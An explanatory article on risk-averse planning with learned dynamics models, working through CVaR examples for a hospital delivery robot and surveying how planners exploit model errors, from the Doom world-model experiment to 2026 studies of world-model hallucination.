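# Risk-averse planning over learned dynamics models and the exploitation of model errors

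## Background: planning inside a learned model and judging plans by their worst outcomes

Risk-averse planning over a learned dynamics model is a method for choosing actions under uncertainty. A program learns from recorded experience how an environment responds to actions. It then simulates each available plan and ranks the plans by how badly they could turn out rather than by their average outcome. Researchers develop such methods for robots, self-driving cars and medical treatment, where one very bad outcome can outweigh many good ones. The simulator comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from rewards. Much of the mathematics for scoring bad outcomes comes from finance.

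### A robot, its routes and its model

A robot that delivers medicines from a hospital pharmacy to a ward can take a short route, along a corridor past the top of a staircase, or a long route through another wing. At any moment, the *state* consists of the robot's position, speed and battery charge, and the people nearby. The robot takes an *action*, such as changing speed or direction, and the environment moves to a new state. The new state depends partly on chance, since a visitor may step out of a doorway. The robot receives *reward* for progress and incurs *cost* for delay and damage. A *policy* is a rule that maps states to actions.

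A Markov decision process formalizes this picture. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. The standard aim is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

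A *dynamics model*, or *world model*, is a learned approximation of the robot's transition function, which the robot is not given. It predicts the next state, and often the reward and cost, from the current state and action. Applying the model repeatedly to its own predictions produces a *rollout*, a simulated run through the building. Definitions differ on what the model must predict. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrow definition, common in reinforcement learning, that requires the next state and the reward. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate safety cost. This addition matters in practice because a planner can put a limit on falls down the stairs only if the model predicts falls as a separate quantity.

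A real robot also can't observe the state directly, so the model must build an internal state from camera images and a memory of the robot's past actions. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something that determines which action is safe. For example, a wet floor by the stairs may hardly change the average delivery time, so a model that learns to predict delivery times can omit it from its internal state.

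### Searching at every step, or practising in advance

A *planner* is the procedure that turns rollouts into behaviour, and it can do so while the robot is driving or beforehand.

In model-predictive control, the planner searches while the robot drives. At each time step it draws many candidate action sequences covering the next few seconds, simulates each one in the dynamics model, and keeps the sequence with the highest total predicted reward. The robot carries out only the first action, then observes its new state, and the planner searches again from there. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced the PETS algorithm, which uses this loop. PETS chooses candidates with the cross-entropy method, which draws new sequences close to earlier ones that scored well, rather than purely at random. On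 the half-cheetah, a standard simulated running task, PETS needed an eighth as much data as Soft Actor-Critic and 1/125 as much as Proximal Policy Optimization, both of which learn without a dynamics model.

Alternatively, a policy can practise inside the model. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, described a widely copied version called MBPO, for model-based policy optimization. It repeats four operations:

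1. Fit the dynamics model to all the real experience so far.
2. Act in the real environment with the current policy and record what happens.
3. Pick recorded states at random and, from each, simulate the current policy for a small number of steps, k.
4. Update the policy on the simulated steps.

The hospital robot would thus rehearse thousands of short stretches of corridor, each starting from a place where it has really been.

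*Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced Dreamer, which applies the same pattern to camera images. One network compresses the images into a compact internal state. A second predicts the next internal state without generating the corresponding image, and a third predicts the reward. Because the states are small, Dreamer can run thousands of rollouts in parallel. The rollouts have a fixed length, so Dreamer also learns a value function, which estimates the reward still to come after the last simulated step. Across 20 visual control tasks, Dreamer reached an average score of 823 after five million real steps, compared with 786 after 100 million for the best model-free competitor.

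A policy trained inside a learned model may never consult that model again once training ends, but it can retain the biases of the experience it learned from, as Wang and colleagues note. If the model was wrong about the staircase, the policy can keep that mistake even after the model is deleted. Developers also use world models only for evaluation, to simulate candidate policies or generate test situations, with no model in the control loop.

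The idea is older than deep learning. Richard Sutton's Dyna algorithm trained on simulated experience in 1990, and Janner and colleagues treat it as the case k = 1 of their own scheme. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber showed that an agent could learn entirely inside simulations generated by a neural network. Today's large visual world models are broader because they learn from enormous video collections and predict whole scenes. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents Dreamer 4, which gets most of its knowledge from video without recorded actions and needs only a little action-labelled data to learn what actions do. *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) uses a video model to simulate a robot's candidate movements, so that a planner can compare them before the robot moves.

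### Ten outcomes, worked by hand

So far the planner has compared routes by their average cost. Suppose it runs ten equally likely rollouts of each route and records the total cost of each rollout in minutes, counting damage as lost time. The costs for the short route are 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 36. In the last rollout, a wheel slips over the top step and the robot waits half an hour for someone to lift it. The costs for the long route are 9, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 11. The averages are 8 and 10 minutes, so a planner that minimises expected cost chooses the short route, past the stairs.

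Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, doubt that expected cost is the right score where safety matters. They ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that a car does not crash on average. Judging by the worst case is too cautious, since a car whose goal is never to crash "would never leave the garage". They want a score between the two, and their leading example is conditional value at risk (CVaR).

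CVaR at level α is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. With α = 0.2 and ten equally likely runs, it is the average of the worst two. The short route's worst two runs take 36 and 6 minutes, so its CVaR is 21 minutes. The long route's worst two both take 11 minutes, so its CVaR is 11 minutes, and it is now the better route by ten minutes.

| α | Runs averaged | CVaR, short route | CVaR, long route |
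|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all ten | 8 | 10 |
| 0.6 | worst six | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 0.5 | worst five | 11.6 | 10.6 |
| 0.2 | worst two | 21 | 11 |
| 0.1 | worst one | 36 | 11 |

At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean. As α shrinks towards zero, CVaR approaches the worst case, and with ten runs it equals the worst case at α = 0.1. The preference flips at α = 0.6. The mathematics doesn't determine which α is right for a hospital, so somebody has to choose it.

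When α does not cut the list at a whole number of runs, a formula that Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, use as their definition still works. For a random cost Z,

CVaR_α(Z) = the minimum over w of { w + (1/α) · E[max(Z − w, 0)] }.

For the short route at α = 0.2, the minimum is at w = 6. Only one run exceeds 6, by 30 minutes and with probability 0.1, so the expected excess is 3 minutes and the formula gives 6 + 5 × 3 = 21 minutes, as before.

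The 6 in that calculation is also a risk measure, called the value at risk. It is the smallest cost that at most a fraction α of the runs exceed, and it ignores how large the costs above it are. If the cost of the slip on the stairs were 360 minutes instead of 36, the value at risk would still be 6, while CVaR would rise from 21 to 183. Majumdar and Pavone report that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, changed its guidelines in 2014 to replace value at risk with CVaR for market risk.

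All these numbers are calculated by applying the measure once, to the total cost of a run. A planner can also apply the measure at every step, which generally makes it more cautious.

### The same number as a change of probabilities

The same 21 minutes can be computed by keeping the ten outcomes and changing their probabilities, and much of the theory of cautious planning depends on this second method. Each run starts with probability 0.1. Multiplying the probabilities of the two worst runs by 1/α, which is 5, and all the others by zero gives the two worst runs probability 0.5 each. The ordinary expected cost is then 0.5 × 36 + 0.5 × 6 = 21. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) gives the same weights for returns, where low values are bad, with 1/α on the worst tail and zero everywhere else.

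These weights are also the most damaging ones available under a simple rule. Imagine an opponent who wants to make the short route look as expensive as possible and who may multiply each outcome's probability by any factor between 0 and 1/α, so long as the probabilities still sum to one. The opponent would load the 36-minute run up to its limit of 0.5 and put the remaining 0.5 on a 6-minute run or on both of them. No other choice does more harm. In symbols,

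CVaR_α(Z) = the maximum of E[ξZ] over all weights ξ with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1.

*Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021) describes CVaR as the expectation under a worst-case perturbed distribution that can raise each outcome's probability by a factor of at most 1/α, which is 20 when α = 0.05.

Chow and colleagues extended the result from single outcomes to whole runs. Their opponent multiplies the transition probabilities at every step by factors whose product along any run may not exceed a budget η. Because the budget covers the whole run, the opponent cannot make the worst thing happen at every step. They proved that the expected cost under the worst such tampering equals the CVaR of the original cost at level 1/η. A planner that minimises CVaR at α = 0.2 therefore also protects itself against a dynamics model whose probabilities are wrong by a combined factor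 of up to five along a run.

This guarantee does not cover outcomes to which the model gives zero probability, a serious limitation for learned models. If the dynamics model gives a slip on the stairs a probability of 1% when the true probability is 4%, a factor of five covers the error. But if the model gives the slip a probability of zero, multiplying by five still gives zero, and no choice of α will make the slip affect the score. Such a slip is a *missed hazard*, a disaster that would happen but that the model does not predict. The reverse error is a *false alarm*, a disaster that the model predicts but that would not happen. Reweighting makes this error worse by multiplying the false alarm's probability by up to 1/α.

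### Chance, ignorance and fixed datasets

How much weight a planner should give a predicted disaster depends partly on why the model's predictions vary. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is randomness in the environment. For example, visitors step out of doorways unpredictably, and recording more trips would not change that. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of data. If the robot has driven the corridor 500 times but has come near the top step only twice, its model of the step is largely guesswork, and more trips there would improve it. The *coverage* of the data is how well they represent the states and actions that the planner may reach.

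The usual tool for separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty is an *ensemble*, several dynamics models trained from the same data. Chua and colleagues used five, each trained on its own random sample of the recorded transitions, with repeats allowed. Each model outputs a mean and a variance for the next state. The variance estimates the aleatoric uncertainty, and disagreement among the five models estimates the epistemic uncertainty. The models should nearly agree in the middle of the corridor, but at the top step one may predict a slip where the other four predict a clean turn.

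In PETS, MBPO and Dreamer, the robot keeps gathering experience. If the planner chooses a plan because of a wrong prediction, the robot eventually tries it, and the new data correct the model. *Offline reinforcement learning* removes that correction, because the policy must be learned from a fixed dataset with no further trials in the environment. Rigter gives robotics and healthcare as natural settings, since both have large historical records and trial and error can be costly or dangerous. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to learn from offline data alone how to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which takes a long chain of preparatory steps. But in situations the data don't cover, the policy can learn to take advantage of the model's mistakes, a failure known as *model exploitation*.

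If the 36-minute run among the short route's ten rollouts came from the one ensemble member that predicts a slip, then 18 of the 21 minutes in the planner's score for that route depend on a single model's prediction about a place the robot has barely visited. The detour is worth the extra time if that prediction is right, but if the step is harmless, the robot will take the longer route for nothing.

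Large visual world models make this situation more common because they can generate many simulated disasters. Waymo (2026), the self-driving car company, describes a world model that simulates tornadoes, floods and a meeting with an elephant, and presents it as a way to explore situations that its fleet never directly observed. The model draws on pre-training on video for these scenes, and the fleet has no records of matching events to check them against. A risk-averse planner gives the most weight to rare and terrible outcomes, which often have the least data behind them. It is therefore important to know how the planner's decisions change when the model gets those outcomes wrong.

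## How a risk-averse planner finds and exploits model errors

A risk-averse planner scores each plan by the worst few of its rollouts, ignoring the rest, and keeps the plan with the best score. Model errors distort these two selections in opposite directions. Selecting the best plan favours plans that look better in the model than they are, including plans whose hazards the model misses. Selecting the worst rollouts favours false alarms, because a disaster that the model predicts by mistake lands among the worst few and can determine the score by itself.

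The two distortions cancel only for errors that make a plan's rollouts differ from one another. If all the rollouts share an error, the risk measure does not reduce it.

### The winner's curse in choosing a plan

Suppose a planner compares 50 plans that are in truth equally good. The model's score for each plan is the true value plus an error, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. No score is biased. But the planner keeps the plan with the best score, which here is simply the plan with the most favourable error. On average, the most favourable of 50 such errors is 2.25σ, so the planner should expect its chosen plan to fall short of the prediction by that amount. For n plans, the average shortfall is

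σ · ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(n−1) dx,

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal.

| Plans compared | 3 | 10 | 50 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overrating of the chosen plan | 0.85σ | 1.54σ | 2.25σ | 3.24σ |

Auction theorists call the same effect the winner's curse, since the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that it occurs in any decision that ranks options by uncertain estimates, even if the estimates are unbiased and the options are not equally good. The chosen plan scores at least as well as the truly best plan, whose score is right on average and whose true value is at least as high as the chosen plan's. So the chosen plan's average score cannot be lower than its average true value, and it is higher whenever errors can change the choice. Smith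 and Winkler (2007), correcting a simulation in their original paper, confirmed that this gap shrinks as the options' true values differ more.

Real planners depart from this calculation in several ways. Similar plans share similar errors, so 1,000 candidates may amount to far fewer independent ones. But the cross-entropy method refines its best candidates, so it can move towards a favourable error instead of finding one by chance. The errors also differ in size. If 25 plans pass through familiar states with σ = 1 and another 25 pass through unfamiliar states with σ = 3, the most favourable error averages about 2 in the familiar group and 5.9 in the unfamiliar one. The chosen plan will therefore usually come from the region where the model has the least data.

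One remedy, used by the planner in *Second Thoughts* (2026), is to override a trained policy only when the predicted gain exceeds the variation among repeated rollouts of the policy's own actions. This removes many gains that are only noise, but not those produced by a model error that recurs in every rollout of the new plan.

CVaR has the same limitation. If the model understates every outcome Z of a plan by the same amount e, then

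CVaR_α(Z − e) = CVaR_α(Z) − e,

whatever the value of α. The shared error reaches the score at full strength, and the winner's curse applies to it exactly as it would with an average. Errors that vary from rollout to rollout widen the spread of outcomes, and CVaR counts that spread against the plan. A risk-averse planner therefore moves away from plans whose rollouts disagree and towards plans whose rollouts agree, even when they agree on something false.

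### Three routes

A constructed example shows how much damage this can do. The hospital robot now has three routes, and a trip that ends in a crash costs 1,000 in total. Route A always costs 10, but the model predicts a crash in 2% of rollouts. Route B costs 30 unless the robot crashes, which happens on 4% of real trips but never in the model. Route C always costs 60, and the model predicts this correctly. The planner minimises CVaR at α = 0.05.

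| Route | Predicted mean | Predicted CVaR | True mean | True CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (false alarm) | 29.8 | 406 | 10 | 10 |
| B (missed hazard) | 30 | 30 | 68.8 | 806 |
| C (modelled correctly) | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Route A's score of 406 is the average cost of the worst 5% of its rollouts, made up of the 2% that crash and another 3% that cost 10: (0.02 × 1,000 + 0.03 × 10) / 0.05 = 406. A planner that minimises average cost takes A, the best route. The cautious planner takes B because its predicted CVaR is 30, but B's true CVaR is 806, and it is the worst route by either measure.

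The average-based planner chose A by luck, because A's average score was better by only 0.2. If the model had shown the false crash in 2.1% of rollouts, that planner would have taken B too. The cautious planner chooses B by a wide margin, and changing α does not fix this mistake. For any α of at least 0.02, A scores 10 + 19.8/α, so B beats A at every α below 0.99. Even more caution does not help, because at α = 0.01, A scores 1,000 and B still scores 30.

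Now suppose the model predicts B's crash in 1% of rollouts, a quarter of the true rate. B's score rises to (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.04 × 30) / 0.05 = 224, and the planner takes C. It would also take C at a much lower predicted crash rate. If a fraction p of B's rollouts crash, with p no more than 5%, B scores 30 + 19,400p, which exceeds 60 once about one rollout in 650 crashes. An average-based planner choosing between B and C would switch only once 3.1% of rollouts crashed, 20 times as many.

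An ensemble can supply that trace of danger. Suppose each of five models provides a fifth of the rollouts, and one of them always predicts a crash on B. Then 20% of B's rollouts crash, the worst 5% all cost 1,000, and B scores 1,000, so the planner chooses C. The robot is safe, though each trip costs 50 more than A's true cost. If all five models miss the crash, B scores 30 and the planner chooses it again. Running more rollouts doesn't change this, because risk aversion only gives more weight to hazards that appear in at least some of the rollouts.

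### How common such reversals are

The three routes were built to produce a reversal, where one option is better in the model but the other is better in reality. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines model exploitation as this kind of reversal. J(π) is the expected return of policy π in the real environment, and Ĵ(π) is its expected return in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ for which J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

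The paper proves that exploitable models are almost unavoidable when the policies can vary continuously. Each policy can be treated as a point in a space, where a small step is a small change in the policy's action probabilities. If some small step raises the return in the model and lowers it in reality, the policies before and after that step form a reversed pair. No such step exists only if the two returns rise in exactly the same direction at every point, in which case the policies have the same ranking in the model as in reality. So apart from trivial cases in which every policy earns the same return, a model is exploitable unless it gets the entire ranking right. Restricting the search to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not prevent this.

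The theorem shows that reversed pairs exist. It does not show that a planner will find one, or that the loss will be large. For this reason the paper also asks when a model can avoid reversals bigger than some tolerance ε. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, no such reversal can occur if the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ) for discount factor γ, is at most

H = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2,

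where δ is the model's largest error in the probabilities of the next state, measured by total variation distance. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H is 11 steps. Reducing the error a hundredfold, to 0.0001, extends the horizon to only 101 steps.

Rare disasters are difficult because δ is the largest error over all states and actions, including those the data never cover, where the error could be close to 1. The safe horizon then shrinks to 1 + ε, little more than a single step. The results also concern expected returns and don't directly apply to CVaR. The three-route example shows that omitting a crash from 4% of outcomes is enough to reverse the CVaR ranking.

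### Early cases: silent monsters and a floating humanoid

The phrase "model exploitation" became common after 2018, partly because of an experiment in Ha and Schmidhuber's *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018). Their agent played a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded games played with random actions and trained a network to predict the next compressed image and whether the agent dies. They then trained a small controller entirely in that network's simulation of the game.

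In early runs, the controller found a way to move so that the simulated monsters never fired in some rollouts. When a fireball began to form, the controller could make it disappear by moving in a certain way. No such trick exists in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber noted that the controller could read the network's hidden state, which is like giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

They tried to prevent the exploit by making the simulation more random. A setting called temperature controls how often the network draws less likely outcomes. The table gives mean survival in steps, with standard deviations.

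| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the simulated monsters never fire, whatever the agent does. The controller earns a nearly perfect score in the model but does worse than random play in the game. The model misses the hazard entirely. A risk measure would not have helped, because almost every rollout ends in survival and even the worst 5% contain no fireballs.

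Higher temperatures bring the fireballs back and make them harder to predict. At 1.15 the model is harder than the real game, and the agent does better in the game than in simulation. At 1.30 the agent's average score is lower but varies much less. The added randomness works here because the network had learned about fireballs and low temperatures were suppressing them. It could not have produced a kind of attack that was absent from the recorded games.

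A simulator can also discard danger that its network predicts. The paper's appendix explains that the simulated agent dies only when the predicted probability of death at a step exceeds 50%. Ha and Schmidhuber chose this cutoff because it was more stable than drawing deaths at random, but it treats a step with a 40% chance of death as safe.

In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) measured exploitation by comparing the reward a planner predicted with the reward it obtained. They ran the same planner on five simulated control tasks, with both the true simulator and learned models. The planner rarely overestimated its reward with the true simulator. It often did with learned models, although the most common gap was zero on four of the tasks. On the fifth, which involves a humanoid body, it overestimated its reward at almost every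 time step, having found actions that made the predicted body float in midair.

In another task, the planner had to swing a ball on a string into a cup, and it tried to pass the ball through the cup's bottom. When Lutter and colleagues ran the models outside planning, the models did predict the collision between ball and cup. The planner's search had found action sequences for which that prediction failed, so a test on ordinary trajectories would have missed the flaw.

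With deterministic models, an ensemble doubled the reward on the ball-and-cup task and raised it by up to 20% on others, but members beyond the fifth added little. Lutter and colleagues concluded that ensembles are "not sufficient to prevent model exploitation". They tested planners that average the reward over the ensemble, so a member that correctly predicts a collision counts no more than the others. A risk-averse score would give that member more influence, but at least one member would still have to predict the collision.

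### Evidence from 2026

Sometimes no ensemble member predicts the danger. Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot that loses track of a hidden obstacle, predicts a clear path and drives into it. In *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in the CARLA driving simulator. Their planner compares 500 candidate action sequences in each of five rounds, using a learned model with a compact internal state. They trained a small classifier to read from that state whether an obstacle lies ahead, then applied it to states the model imagined at later and later steps of a rollout.

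Kwon and colleagues report the classifier's performance as AUC, the probability that it ranks a random scene with an obstacle above a random scene without one, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.85 on states built from real camera images, but it fell to 0.79 after one imagined step and 0.71 after 15 as the obstacle faded from the simulated future. The model also had five prediction heads, whose disagreement was meant to indicate uncertainty. Their disagreement had an AUC of only 0.52 for detecting an obstacle, as the heads agreed with one another while losing the same information. The car avoided all nine obstacles when the planner had mechanisms that gave it their true coordinates, but none after Kwon and colleagues removed those mechanisms.

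This is the worst case from the three-route example, in which all five models miss the crash. The study covers only one trained model and stationary obstacles. Part of the measured fading may come from the classifier, which was trained only on states from real images, but the ensemble result does not depend on that classifier. Kwon and colleagues' planner was not risk-averse, but a penalty on disagreement would not have helped, because there was no disagreement to penalize.

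Models miss hazards partly because robots' training data mostly show success. In one case from *MiraBench* (2026), a set of tests for robot world models, the instruction specifies that the robot fails to lift a milk carton, but the generated video shows the robot lifting it cleanly. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for example by loosening the grip or releasing an object early, and carried out the altered sequences to see which ones failed. A standard model predicted success for 80% of 484 sequences that had failed in simulation. It gave successes and failures almost identical values, so its predictions barely distinguished between them.

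Xu and colleagues then retrained the model with a separate set of altered sequences, both failed and successful, added to its data. The share of failures that it predicted as successes fell substantially, to 30% (38% on average over four training runs), but the share of real successes that it predicted as failures rose from 31% to 38%. Overall, the model became better at telling successes from failures, and its AUC rose from 0.50 to 0.74. On a different group of tasks, the model predicted success for only 2.5% of failures, but it also predicted failure for 99% of successes. It was useless on these tasks, though it would have looked safe if only missed failures were counted. A risk-averse planner using it would have rejected nearly every action.

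Policies trained inside learned dynamics models can learn to exploit the models' errors. In some comparison runs reported in *PlayWorld* (2026), robot policies partly collapsed into actions that made no sense in reality but had high predicted reward. This happened most when a policy kept returning to a narrow set of imagined high-reward states. But *PlayWorld* also reports that policies can improve in imperfect models, as long as false predictions do not dominate the updates that matter on real trajectories.

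Other experiments find little exploitation. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task in which a two-link pendulum must swing upright, using three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper credits short rollouts and replanning at every step, though short rollouts can also cause overestimation. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) tested whether planners that follow the model's gradients exploit it more than planners that sample actions at random. At the shortest planning horizon, every planner overestimated its return by 2.05 to 2.19. A purely gradient-based planner was the most optimistic at longer horizons, but a planner that combined gradients with sampling was no worse than sampling alone. The paper attributes the general optimism to how its value function was fitted, not to the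 search.

These results are evidence against the idea that stronger search always increases exploitation. They are weaker evidence about disasters because they compare average returns. Route B's crash happens on 4% of trips, so a test of 30 episodes would have a 29% chance of containing no crash, in which case the predicted cost would perfectly match the real cost in those episodes.

### Why false alarms last longer than missed hazards

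A planner that keeps learning will eventually correct some of its model's errors, but only in the situations it visits. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou et al., 2026) shows that it matters which policy collects the new data. It trained robot policies inside a video world model, and their success rate in the model kept rising while their real success rate lagged behind, because the policies had moved away from the behaviour the model was trained on. Updating the model with 1,000 new trajectories from the improved policy brought the two rates closer together. On two groups of simulated tasks, the final policies succeeded 82.5% of the time, compared with 77.5% when the extra 1,000 trajectories came from the original policy and 75.8% with no extra data.

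With a cautious planner, the two kinds of model error therefore last for different lengths of time. Suppose the robot in the three-route example updates its model after every trip. It starts on Route B, where the model misses the crash. Each safe trip appears to confirm the model, and there is a 36% chance that the robot completes 25 trips without a crash. Only a crash can correct the error. When one happens, it costs 1,000, the model begins to predict crashes on B, and the planner switches to Route C.

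The robot then stays on route C. Trips along C provide no information about route A, so A keeps its false alarm and its score of 406. The robot loses 50 more than necessary on every trip, and after 20 trips the excess equals the loss from one crash. The average-based planner would have avoided this, since it would have started on A, met no crashes and gradually unlearned the false alarm.

Caution also raises the amount of evidence needed to correct an overestimated risk. Suppose staff steer the robot along A to collect data. The planner will not prefer A to C until the model's predicted crash rate on A falls from 2% to about 0.25%, which will take more than a handful of safe trips.

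Bad luck can create false alarms that last just as long. If B's true crash rate were 0.1%, its true CVaR would be 49.4, and B would be a better choice than C. But if a crash happened in the first 25 trips, a model fitted to the trips so far would estimate the rate at 4% or more. The planner would then stop choosing B and never collect the safe trips that would lower the estimate.

Some planners counter this by seeking out uncertainty. Kwon and colleagues' planner adds a small bonus for actions on which its prediction heads disagree, so that the car gathers data where the model's predictions are uncertain. A risk-averse planner usually avoids these actions, because disagreement widens the spread of predicted outcomes and worsens the score. Offline reinforcement learning doesn't allow this kind of exploration, so false alarms and missed hazards both remain in the model until the policy is deployed.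 After that, only the missed hazards are likely to be noticed.

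## Fitting the model and estimating where it is wrong

Many of a model's false alarms and missed hazards arise during training, because the usual training objective gives no extra weight to states where a disaster could begin. Developers can try to estimate where the trained model is wrong before a planner relies on it. The best estimates rank the model's errors fairly well but are less reliable about their size, and they can miss an error completely when every model in an ensemble makes the same mistake.

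### Why training neglects rare states

Developers usually fit a dynamics model by minimising its average loss over N recorded transitions,

L(θ) = (1/N) · Σ ℓ(predicted next state, recorded next state),

where θ stands for the model's parameters and ℓ measures the error of one prediction, for example as a squared difference. Every transition counts equally, so a type of state that makes up 0.1% of the data contributes 0.1% of the terms.

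Suppose the hospital robot has recorded 100,000 transitions, only 100 of them near the top step. The model's squared error is 50 near the step and 1 everywhere else, so its average loss is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 50 = 1.049. Removing the error near the step would lower the loss by 0.05. Reducing the error everywhere else by 5% would lower it by about the same amount, but the model would still be badly wrong about the stairs. A validation set drawn at random from the same data would have about the same proportions, so the error near the step would have little effect on the validation loss too.

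Crashes are rarer still. Route B in the three-route example crashes on 4% of trips. If a trip has 500 transitions and the slip that causes the crash is one of them, slips make up 0.008% of the data. Leaving them out hardly changes the loss but lowers the route's CVaR from 806 to 30.

### How small errors grow over a rollout

A planner needs predictions many steps ahead. Suppose the model's one-step error is at most ε, and the true dynamics multiply the difference between two states by at most L at each step. The error after each step is then at most L times the previous error, plus a new error of ε. After H steps it is at most

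ε · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = ε · (L^H − 1)/(L − 1),

or Hε when L = 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a bound of the same order. With a one-step error of 1 cm, the bound grows as follows.

| L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 cm | 9.9 cm |
| 1 | 10 cm | 50 cm |
| 1.1 | 16 cm | 11.6 m |

The bound assumes that ε also holds in the states the rollout reaches because of prediction errors. *SkyJEPA* (2026), which presents a dynamics model for small drones, points out that each prediction starts from a state already shifted by earlier errors. If the shift moves the rollout outside the training data, ε may increase.

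Not every system amplifies errors. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) trained one-step models on simulated linear systems whose stability they could set. In stable systems the error soon levelled off. Accuracy fell quickly as the systems approached instability, and in unstable systems the errors grew too fast to plot. The system's dynamics affected the error more than the choice of model did. This is a problem for the robot at the top step, where a difference of one centimetre can determine whether a wheel stays on the landing.

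One remedy is to train the model on its own rollouts, so that the loss includes accumulated errors. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) rebuilt a dynamics model for a four-legged robot and trained one version on single steps and another on rollouts, using ten recorded episodes and holding out two at a time. At 368 steps, the single-step version had 5.9 times the error of the rollout version, and it was worse on all ten held-out episodes.

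### When a better model gives worse plans

A model that predicts more accurately can still lead to worse plans. In experiments by Lutter and colleagues, training on rollouts of three to five steps gave the highest rewards. Longer training rollouts kept reducing the prediction error, but on two tasks they also reduced the reward. On the ball-and-cup task, planning earned a high reward only with models that used a coarse time step, although their squared error was about ten times that of models with finer steps. The exact path predicted for the ball after a collision mattered little, as long as the model didn't let the ball pass through the cup.

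In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the underlying problem, which is that training maximises the likelihood of recorded transitions under the model, while the planner maximises reward. They took a model with which the planner earned a reward of 176 on cart-pole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole, and adjusted its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, and the likelihood improved slightly.

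As a partial remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave transitions less weight the further they lay from an expert's trajectory. This helped on small datasets, but performance declined when the training data lay too close to that trajectory, because the model wasn't robust to small departures from it. The same weighting could be dangerous for a risk-averse planner, because experts avoid the top step and its transitions would count for even less. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) survey many other proposed remedies in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, and describe the best way to learn a model as still unresolved.

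### Hallucination as a shortage of data

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, argue that these failures are mainly a coverage problem. They call a prediction a hallucination if it looks plausible but departs from the true dynamics. To study hallucination, they built MMBench2, a dataset of 65,600 trajectories (427 hours of video) from 210 simulated tasks, ranging from robot manipulation to arcade games. The dataset includes every action and reward, and the simulators are available for checking predictions. The 20 largest tasks supply 26% of the frames and the 20 smallest only 0.7%, so frames drawn at random would almost never come from the smallest tasks.

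On 200 of the tasks, they trained a world model with 350 million parameters that follows the design of Dreamer 4. A tokenizer compresses each video frame into a code and can turn codes back into images. A dynamics model then predicts the next code from earlier codes and actions. Hansen and Wang found a different kind of hallucination at each stage:

- *Perceptual hallucination* belongs to the tokenizer and occurs before any prediction. Shown an unfamiliar maze, the tokenizer may put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from the training data.
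- *Action-marginalized hallucination* belongs to the dynamics model's use of actions. The predicted future hardly changes when the action changes, so a planner could not learn from this model that braking prevents a fall.
- *Scene-diverging hallucination* appears over multi-step rollouts, as impossible events. In the game Pong, a ball that has left the court may jump back into play.

The last kind is an obvious source of missed hazards, since the model can cancel a loss that has already happened.

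Hansen and Wang also developed three warning signals that need no labels and no further training. The first decodes a predicted code into an image, encodes the image again and measures how much the code has changed. The model generates a code by removing noise over several small steps, and the second signal measures how much its estimate of the final result still changes in the later steps. The third is the variance across several predictions of the next code, each generated from different random noise. All three rise when a lot is moving in the scene, so they divide each signal by the typical amount of change.

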